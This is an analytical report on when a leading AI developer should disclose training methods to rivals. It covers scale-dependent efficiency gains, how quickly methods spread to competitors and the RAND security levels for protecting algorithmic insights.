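A leader may be willing to share an input with an ally or customer but still worry about who gets it next. The Bureau of Industry and Security saw some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls. The National Academies panel's criterion about friendly nations reflects the same problem, since restricting an American source achieves little if a rival can get the technology from an ally that guards it less carefully. The leader therefore has to assess the input's least secure holder, which may not be the direct recipient.

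Whether the leader can stop sharing an input depends largely on how it is shared. A provider can end hosted access to a model but cannot take back copied weights. China's draft export controls of October 2026 make a roughly similar distinction. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the overseas deployment of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access through application programming interfaces, which let outside software send requests to a model. Commercial motives could also explain the exemption, since Chinese companies sell this kind of access abroad.

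Agreements can also include a right to stop sharing. The National Academies panel wanted scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union to have a cancellation clause, for use if the Soviet side sent people other than those agreed or exploited the programme for intelligence. But the panel was most concerned about the "know-how" that visitors gained by taking part in American research for long periods, which cancellation would not remove. A right to stop is most useful when the recipient depends on continuing supply, such as regular updates or access to a hosted model, and is of little use if the first delivery contains nearly everything.

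The last question is what the leader gains from sharing, and sometimes it gains from the rival's use of the input. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount the case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which also lists differential gain among the risks of such cooperation. The Americans benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident or without orders, and early versions of the device were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. The case also does well on most of the other questions, which may be why people cite it so often.

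More often, the leader hopes to learn something in return. The National Academies panel recommended reserving part of one exchange programme for fields in which the two countries were roughly equal, where each side would presumably have something to teach.

Refusing to share also does harm at home. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, officials must consider how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States, as well as its development abroad. The harm matters more the longer the contest lasts. Quist reports that in 1945 a committee of senior Manhattan Project scientists saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same secrecy would weaken the country disastrously over twenty years. Similarly, an AI leader that expects the decisive period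 to come within two years has a stronger case for secrecy than one that expects to compete for decades.

### A simple score

A leader with several possible disclosures needs some way to compare them. The following score is the author's own illustration and does not come from published work:

**score = ln(gain to the rival) × probability that the rival lacks the input × months until the rival would get it**

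The gain is the factor by which the input multiplies the rival's effective compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. Gains from separate methods multiply, so their logarithms add. An input that the rival cannot use has a gain of 1 and a score of 0. A score of 1 is equivalent to giving the rival about 2.7 times its effective compute for one month.

| Disclosure | Gain to the rival | Probability that the rival lacks it | Months until it would get it | Score |
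|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, probably leaking | 3 | 50% | 4 | 2.2 |
| Small gain, well hidden | 1.2 | 100% | 24 | 4.4 |

Disclosing the method with the smaller gain would do more harm, because the rival would otherwise go without it for two years. A leader that considered only the size of the gain would guard the wrong method.

The score covers one rival at a time, so a leader planning to publish an input would have to repeat the calculation for each competitor. It also leaves out the leader's own benefit from publishing, which should be weighed against the help to rivals.

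### What the score leaves out

The calculation covers only the time until the rival would have got the input anyway, but an early start can have effects after that. A rival that receives a threefold gain four months early can run more experiments in those months and may make its next discovery sooner. Third parties can also improve a published method. Shevlane and Dafoe note that even a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply. A rival that could not use the original paper might be able to use software that somebody else writes a few months later.

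The score also ignores where the rival starts. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 100 units of effective compute. A threefold gain takes one rival from 20 units to 60, still well short, and another from 40 to 120, but both cases get the same score if the probability and the wait are the same. A rival at 90 units would need only a 1.2-fold gain. For capabilities that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, a leader should therefore check separately whether sharing the input could take a rival past the threshold, and not let a low score outweigh that risk.

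Small disclosures are easy to approve one at a time, but they can add up to a large gain for a rival. Suppose a company allows any disclosure that scores below 2, and its researchers publish ten methods that would each have stayed exclusive for a year. If each method multiplies the rival's effective compute by 1.1, each scores about 1.1 and passes. Together they multiply the rival's effective compute by about 2.6 and score 11.4.

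A company could catch this by keeping a running total, but the total would still be too low if the methods work better together than apart. Quist reports a related concern among the scientists who drew up the first guide to declassifying atomic research. They advised against distributing the whole guide, even to the people doing the declassifying, because it gave an overall picture of the project. They wanted each reviewer to have only the part needed for their own work.

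Errors in the estimates may be the most serious problem. Experts disagree widely even about how fast AI methods improve in general. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall 60-fold in a year, compared with about threefold in some other estimates. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

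The disagreement changes the score by a factor of almost four if a leader uses these figures as a rough guide to the wait. A rival needs 12 months to make up a threefold disadvantage in efficiency if progress is threefold a year, but just over three months if it is 60-fold.

A single wrong estimate can also reverse the ranking of the two disclosures in the earlier example. If the rival would have discovered the well-hidden method after 10 months rather than 24, its score falls from 4.4 to 1.8, below the 2.2 of the method with the larger gain. The ranking reverses too if the well-hidden method's true gain is 1.09 rather than 1.2, which lowers its score to 2.1. Benchmark results may not be precise enough to distinguish a gain of 1.09 from one of 1.2.

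If the other figures stay the same, the ranking depends on whether the small gain would stay exclusive for more or less than about 12 months. If the leader cannot tell which is more likely, it cannot reliably use the score to choose between the two options.

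## How much a training method is worth to a developer with less compute

A leading developer usually knows how much a training method helps in its own large training runs. Before disclosing the method, it needs to know how much the method would help a rival that may have a tenth or a thousandth of its compute. The rival's gain can be much smaller than the leader's, though for a few methods it may be larger. The rival can be a company or a state, but nearly all the evidence comes from companies' language models and small academic experiments.

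### The gain as a function of compute

Researchers often express a method's benefit as one number, such as a threefold compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces that number with a function, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a given performance, the new method needs only C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 1,000 units and the new one needs 250, then f(1,000) is 4. A single published figure is the value of f at one level of compute.

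Some methods have a constant f. If f is 2, the method halves the compute needed by both a student and a company with a huge data centre. With a scale-dependent method, f changes with C, and usually grows as C does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the difference using a line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A method with constant f shifts the whole line, while a scale-dependent method makes the line steeper, so the benefit grows with compute.

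*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a limit set by the developer's training compute. A developer at that limit gains nothing from further algorithmic progress until it gets more compute, so a leader could teach it a better method without helping it immediately. Real methods are less extreme, but a method that helps more at larger scales may still be safer to disclose to a rival with little compute, because the rival would get only the small gain available at its own scale.

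### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, often an older one. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. Rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original Transformer's scheme. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

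The gains were smaller in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, they measured a combined gain from the changes of only a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the individual results. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Testing a new component by swapping the old one back in may overstate its value, because the rest of the system was built to work with the new one. A leader that multiplies individually measured gains may therefore overestimate what a bundle of methods is worth to a rival.

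They then tested whether the gains depend on scale by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of similar sizes. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one token at a time. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers made error fall faster with added compute, while the four post-2017 changes hardly altered that rate. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one error threshold and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute levels of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, gives it about a 77-fold advantage.

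The fits also show how fast the advantage grows with compute. Part of the prediction error is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers. Setting the two errors equal gives an f(C) proportional to C^0.28 (since 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28), where C is the compute an LSTM would need. The advantage grows faster when developers are compared by the chips they actually have, because multiplying Transformer compute by ten is equivalent to multiplying LSTM compute by about 24.

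Suppose a leader has ten times a rival's compute and only the leader uses Transformers. If switching to Transformers would multiply the rival's effective compute by ten, then by these exponents it has multiplied the leader's by about 24. The second row of the table shows a method that gives the leader the same multiplier but gives that multiplier at every scale.

| Method | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Leader's advantage before disclosure | Leader's advantage after disclosure |
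|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-dependent, like the Transformer | 24 times | 10 times | 240 times | 24 times |
| Equal at every scale | 24 times | 24 times | 240 times | 10 times |

The leader gives up a great deal in both cases, but it keeps more of its advantage with the scale-dependent method. The table measures effective compute in LSTM terms. In Transformer terms, the leader's advantage after disclosure is tenfold, because it has ten times the chips. Ten times the compute still improves model quality more with Transformers, cutting avoidable error by about 19%, compared with about 14% for LSTMs.

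The estimated value of a method can depend entirely on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the gain over those is assumed to stay at a factor of two. A leader should therefore use the rival's current method as the baseline, since a disclosure that would have been worth a factor of 29 to a developer of LSTMs is worth nothing to one that already trains Transformers.

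### Extending the results to large models

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published language models, that algorithmic progress had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This is equivalent to halving the compute needed every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times at small scale, even after adding other researchers' estimates for data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts.

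Scale dependence could explain much of the rest. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, the total gain rose to a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounted for a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from replacing Kaplan scaling, which puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, with the later Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and training text equally.

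The Chinchilla rule can be stated in one sentence, but its value depends heavily on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times for a training run of 10^20 operations and about 7 times for one of 10^23. A university group would hardly have noticed the difference, but a large company could have saved most of the cost of a run.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The experiments stopped at roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations, so the curves extend at least four orders of magnitude beyond them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the work, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The total also depends on a small difference between two exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while still matching the measurements at 10^16 operations,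 gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The rise from 7.9 to 29 occurred within or near the range of the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work on speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers.

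The figure of 22,000 is also uncertain. Epoch AI points out that Ho and colleagues assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimate of annual progress by up to a factor of nine. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so their agreement is less impressive than it first seems.

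### Methods that need scale and methods that don't

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classifies individual methods as compute-independent (roughly, f is constant) or compute-dependent (roughly, f grows with C).

They used published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary embeddings. If this pattern holds generally, the methods most valuable to a leader are also the ones a small rival can use least.

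Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, in versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
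| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The last two methods improved with size, as the classification predicts, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may help small developers more than large ones. One reported gain is also inconsistent with the paper's definition. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Because of this inconsistency and because it covers only two model sizes, the experiment is weak support for the classification.

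A training method can save time for a rival with few chips even if it doesn't use fewer operations. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to suit the memory of a graphics chip, without reducing the number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Sanderson and colleagues also discuss DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. The two models differed in several training methods as well as in the chips used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of any one method. Still, Epoch AI notes that the most effective methods DeepSeek used were compute-dependent.

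DeepSeek had far less compute than the largest American companies, but it had enough for methods that work best at scale. A leader therefore can't rely too heavily on scale dependence to keep a shared method from helping rivals. The benefit to a rival depends on how much compute it has in absolute terms. A rival with a tenth of a very large compute budget may get most of the benefit, while a university with a millionth of it may get none.

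### Evidence from 809 finished models

Experiments can isolate one method at a time, but only at scales that researchers can afford. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took the opposite approach and compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and fitted this equation:

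**ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder**

The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field, and the company effect measures a developer's lasting advantage over small developers. Dividing either effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The effect for the latest period is 0.69, so a developer in the first year of the data needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last nine months to reach the same score.

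Differences between companies were larger. Small developers would have needed about 61 times more compute than the most efficient developers to get the same results, but only 2.3 times more than DeepSeek. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers in the company effect, so the factor of 61 doesn't estimate what a rival would gain from reading a company's methods. Among models from the same company, after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

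Mertens and colleagues attribute about 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used almost 5,000 times as much training compute. The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, but compute remained the main factor when the researchers excluded those models.

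Reaching lower scores came to require much less compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 operations to 10^21.4. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. With small developers included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold. Part of this decline may reflect training on the outputs of larger models. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute when this happens, so the larger model's contribution looks like an efficiency gain.

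The equation assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, so the figure of 7.5 cannot show whether large developers gained more. Separate regressions for the major developers give weak evidence that the gain depends on scale. Applying the same conversion to the published coefficients gives a shared gain of about 51 for the half of their models with more compute, and only about 1.7 for the other half. But each half has just 61 models, and the smaller gain is statistically indistinguishable from none. Errors in the estimated compute of closed models could also inflate the larger figure.

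The "80–90% compute" figure also understates how much methods matter. Almost all recent language models are Transformers, a design that makes large amounts of compute so productive, and the regression counts that benefit as part of compute's contribution. A rival with plenty of chips but no knowledge of Transformers would not get as much from them. The result is therefore better evidence about small improvements to a shared set of methods than about a leader disclosing the next major design.

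### Reasoning models and later estimates

Mertens and colleagues used data through March 2025 and excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute when these models were included, though compute was still the largest factor.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times more pre-training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. However, a reasoning model needs more compute for every answer, so a developer with few chips may be able to train one but struggle to serve many users or run large numbers of agents.

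Reasoning training may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Small models also seem to plateau at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought considers some scale dependence likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it. No one has measured f(C) for reasoning training as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

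Broader estimates of annual progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on Ho and colleagues' work. Epoch AI suggests about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The 60-fold estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes reasoning models, and a commenter objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress, but accepted that extra compute at answer time may be substituting for training compute. In October 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that sources still differed by an order of magnitude.

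Epoch AI also observes that capabilities had recently improved over a year with little growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is probably the reason. The 80–90% figure therefore probably overstates the importance of training compute at today's frontier, though it remains the best estimate of its kind for the period it covers.

### Keeping up and reaching a fixed capability

A training method can bring a particular capability within a rival's reach even if it does little to help the rival match the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They model performance as a function of what a developer spends on compute, and assume that this function rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. This produces an "access effect", in which a given level of performance costs less, and a "performance effect",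 in which a given budget buys better performance.

As training becomes more efficient, a large investor reaches a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last. By then the large investor has something better, so all three have gained access to better capabilities but remain in the same order.

According to Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell to 10^21.4 operations while the best model's compute rose to an estimated 10^27.6. The developer of the small model could match an old result with a fiftieth of the compute originally needed, but the best model had used more than a million times as much as the small one.

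In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has equal access to better algorithms. They later drop this assumption because leading companies had begun to keep their methods secret. When a leader discloses a method, access becomes closer to equal again, as in the basic model. The leader keeps the advantage of its larger budget, but developers with less funding reach a given capability sooner than they would have if the method had stayed secret.

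The access effect matters most to a leader that fears the spread of a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do, but they warn that in biotechnology even a much better model may not prevent the harm.

The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Classifiers for handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute is now almost worthless for that task. A leader near the ceiling has little room to improve, so disclosing its method helps others catch up completely. But where only relative performance counts, as in algorithmic trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

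Experts disagree about how quickly better training methods let small developers reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that efficiency improves threefold to 60-fold a year, and warns that developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that no government monitors. Forethought argues that such estimates are too high for a world with capped compute, since much of the measured progress came from applying ever more compute to methods whose benefits depend on scale. It calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for a budget fixed at 10^18 operations, compared with about every seven months at the frontier. Almost all of the improvement at the fixed budget came from the switch to Transformers.

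This is compatible with the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found, which took place at about 10^21 to 10^23 operations, at least a thousand times the scale of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. That fall also includes better data and probably some learning from larger models, which the experiments left out. A leader should therefore not assume that a rival with 10^22 operations gains as little from new methods as a university laboratory with 10^17.

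### Classifying real methods

The evidence is good enough to sort a few well-known, already public methods by how much they would help a developer with little compute.

| Method | Evidence at small scale | Evidence at larger scale | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | Gain of 7.9 | Gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, by extrapolation | Scale-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Hard to train and measure | Estimates from 2 to 20, rising with compute in some studies | Probably scale-dependent |
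| Rotary embeddings | Gain of 1.4 to 1.9 | Gain of 1.35 in the larger nanoGPT model | Useful at every scale tested |
| Filtering training data | Clear benefit | Possible harm with enough compute | Most useful at small scale |

Mixture of experts is the most disputed entry. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant gain of about 2x. Forethought cites two later studies, one that puts the gain at 7x for 10^22 operations and another that puts it at 20x for 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute. A leader could therefore be fairly confident that a large rival benefits more than a small one, but would not know how much either gains, because the studies disagree about the size of the gain at any given scale.

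Data filtering, by contrast, may be worth more to a developer with less compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The podcast suggests that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study that found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, a leader that no longer needs its filtering method could think it nearly worthless, even though a smaller rival would find it very useful.

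A leader can measure f directly for a method that is still secret. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate upwards because they lacked compute, but a leader only has to run the method at the smaller rival's scale, which costs a fraction of the leader's own training budget. It should use the rival's likely baseline and test together all the methods it plans to disclose, since their combined gain may be smaller than the product of their separate gains.

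Such a test measures only what the rival would gain today. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival whose compute grew at that rate would have ten times its current compute in under a year and a half, and its gain from a method that scales like the Transformer would then be about 2.4 times larger.

Disclosure can also give a small rival the result of an experiment it could not have run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unremarkable or even harmful in small experiments, so a developer without much compute cannot tell it from a bad idea. When a leading developer reports that such a method works at large scale, the rival can plan its next cluster around that result, even if the method is useless on the chips it has now.

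A scale-dependent method becomes harder to keep secret from a rival as the rival gains compute. Forethought gives the example of a world with today's compute where nobody had yet discovered the Transformer. Even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly overlook it. Secrecy about such a method may therefore protect a leader best against rivals about to acquire a lot of compute, and only for a limited time after they do.

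## How long a training method stays exclusive

A rival gains less from learning a training method if it would soon have found the method anyway. In this section, a rival can be a company or a state, because most of the evidence on timing comes from competition between companies, while the best-known argument for secrecy concerns China.

A method is exclusive from the day its developer first uses it until a rival can use it too. At first, nobody else knows that the method works. Later the developer launches a product or announces a result, and rivals start trying to reproduce it. Most published comparisons count only the time after the launch.

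### How methods reach competitors

A paper can give rivals a method's main idea and settings, and released code saves them some of the engineering. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have finished a comparable model about two weeks sooner. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time researchers, would have saved about two months.

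Downloadable weights reveal a model's design and let outsiders study the effects of its training. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside* (May 2026), Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, say that outsiders can learn many of the important aspects of training from open-weight models, including reinforcement learning, although developers still keep some things secret, such as the mixture of training data.

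Methods also spread through conversation. Buck, who drafted the post, reports that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets, and that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and spies and criminals can steal documents or code. Outside evaluators are another possible route. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets.

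Simply learning that a method works can also prompt a rival to start a similar project. The GPT-3 case studies offer a guess that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Insider knowledge, the GPT-3 paper and the excitement after its publication could all have contributed, and the case studies could not separate their effects. A leading developer that blocks only one of these routes may therefore gain less time than it expects.

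### How long copying takes

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew some general features of the design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations, which DeepMind published on the day the team released its own system, RoseTTAFold.

RoseTTAFold, the copy of AlphaFold 2, was still clearly less accurate. It scored 80.3% on one measure in a protein-prediction contest, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, which may explain part of the difference. The general approach stayed exclusive for less than seven months, but some details still had value when DeepMind published them.

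Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of the announcement. When several companies can rediscover a training method, it stays secret only until one of them publishes it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in January 2025, when it released its R1 model and described a training method that developers without their own could use.

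*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares open-weight models with the closed models that began each recent stage of AI development. The table combines the paper's results for the last two stages with the earlier cases.

| Leader's model | What a competitor achieved | Time after release or publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | DeepMind trained a better model | 7 months |
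| GPT-3 | Meta released an equally good model's weights | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Academics came close to its accuracy | 7 months |
| o1-preview | An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched its benchmark scores | 8.5 months |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 passed its benchmark scores | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 passed its benchmark scores | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues find that the time to catch up has roughly halved with each stage, and conclude that "nothing stays secret forever". But the first stage includes only a few models, and the tests differ between stages.

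Other measurements give longer or shorter delays. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page put the delay in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* reports a delay of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are mostly private. Developers can train for public tests more easily, so private ones may measure the delay better.

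All these figures describe models, and a training method can stay exclusive for a longer or shorter time than they indicate. A company that trains on a leader's outputs may match the leader's scores without learning its training method. Another company may understand the method fully but lack the chips to use it.

A rival that learned a training method on the day a model launched would still need time to train its own model. Epoch AI uses a three-month training run as an illustration. If the rival would otherwise need eight months to catch up, with the last three spent on training, disclosure at launch would save it at most five months.

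### The months before launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The wait was longer for reasoning models. Buck and Anders note that Q*, an early version of OpenAI's work on these models, existed by November 2023, ten months before o1 was released.

Counting from a product's launch can greatly understate how long a method was exclusive. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview but about 14 months after Q* was known to exist. If OpenAI had published a working method in November 2023, it might have saved DeepSeek most of a year or more. But Q* may not have been a finished method at that point, so 14 months is only a rough guide.

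A company can also delay publishing a method that is ready. According to estimates in the GPT-3 case studies, OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published the paper on Gopher, a better model, nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they worried about misuse.

Commercial reasons for withholding research have since become more prominent. A Financial Times report, excerpted on Slashdot in April 2025, described a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" generative AI papers. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. Managers blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about the company's Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

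Many AI companies rarely publish in scientific outlets. John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford looked for papers and preprints from 317 private AI companies that had each been worth over $1 billion, and found that more than half had never led one (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). A researcher quoted in the article explains that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, but AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Another researcher says nobody pays Google for the parts of the Transformer it patented. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which AI companies often prefer, so it understates how much they disclose.

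Buck and Anders tried to express the value of inside access as a single number. Buck's median guess is that working at a leading AI company is as useful as being able to see now what an outsider will know in 2.5 months. The guess is about information that helps make AI safer, and Buck already hears a lot from company researchers. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median figure, but nobody has done a proper survey.

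A competitor could value the same access very differently, because it would most want new algorithms and network designs, which Buck and Anders consider the least important kind of inside knowledge for their purposes. The estimate is also an average over everything an employee knows. If most inside information becomes public within weeks, the average can be 2.5 months even though a few methods stay secret for a year.

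### Why valuable methods are hard to guard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of how to protect such methods. It defines algorithmic insights as "the novel techniques, methods, and design know-how that materially improve" AI systems. The definition covers training, later adjustments to a trained model and ways of running it more efficiently. It excludes raw data, weights and general knowledge that is already public.

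An insight leaks more easily if it is a short idea that people can remember and repeat rather than a large program, if many engineers need it, or if it is visible in a product's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for how long an insight stays useful to its holder, which depends on how soon someone else discovers it and how soon something better replaces it.

Their appendix gives dozens of examples, and the table applies these properties to four of them. The judgements in its last two columns are inferred from the descriptions.

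| Example | What a rival would have to learn | Could it tell from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps | A sentence or two | Often, from the model's answers |
| The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data | A simple rule | Probably not, if the developer hides both |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A short idea, but a long recipe for making it work well | Partly, from how the model behaves |
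| ZeRO, which divides an optimizer's data among chips | A substantial amount of code | Probably not |

The Chinchilla rule was valuable and easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong relationship between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. They note that even the Transformer's central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call. All the examples in the appendix are already public, so they show what a valuable secret might look like but not how long companies can keep one.

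A stolen training method is also useful for longer than stolen model weights. A thief can run the weights immediately, but can use a better training method in every later model. A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use the method could still sell it to someone who has them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission, grouped into nine categories. These include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, surveillance, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Most also threaten model weights, but six are specific to insights, such as getting an employee to talk, questioning a former employee or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

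The 20 experts who advised the study were most worried about people. They judged several attacks feasible even for one person with a few days and $1,000, because these attacks depend on mistakes such as exposed passwords. The study doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed.

### What stronger security costs

RAND's five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. The measures are cumulative, and the table lists only a few for each level.

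| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's budget for the operation | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | Up to $10,000 | They share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Up to $1 million for an outside group | They cannot use personal devices for research, and formal barriers separate projects |
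| 4 | Leading state-backed hackers | Up to $10 million | They need a second person's approval for the most sensitive material and face strict travel rules |
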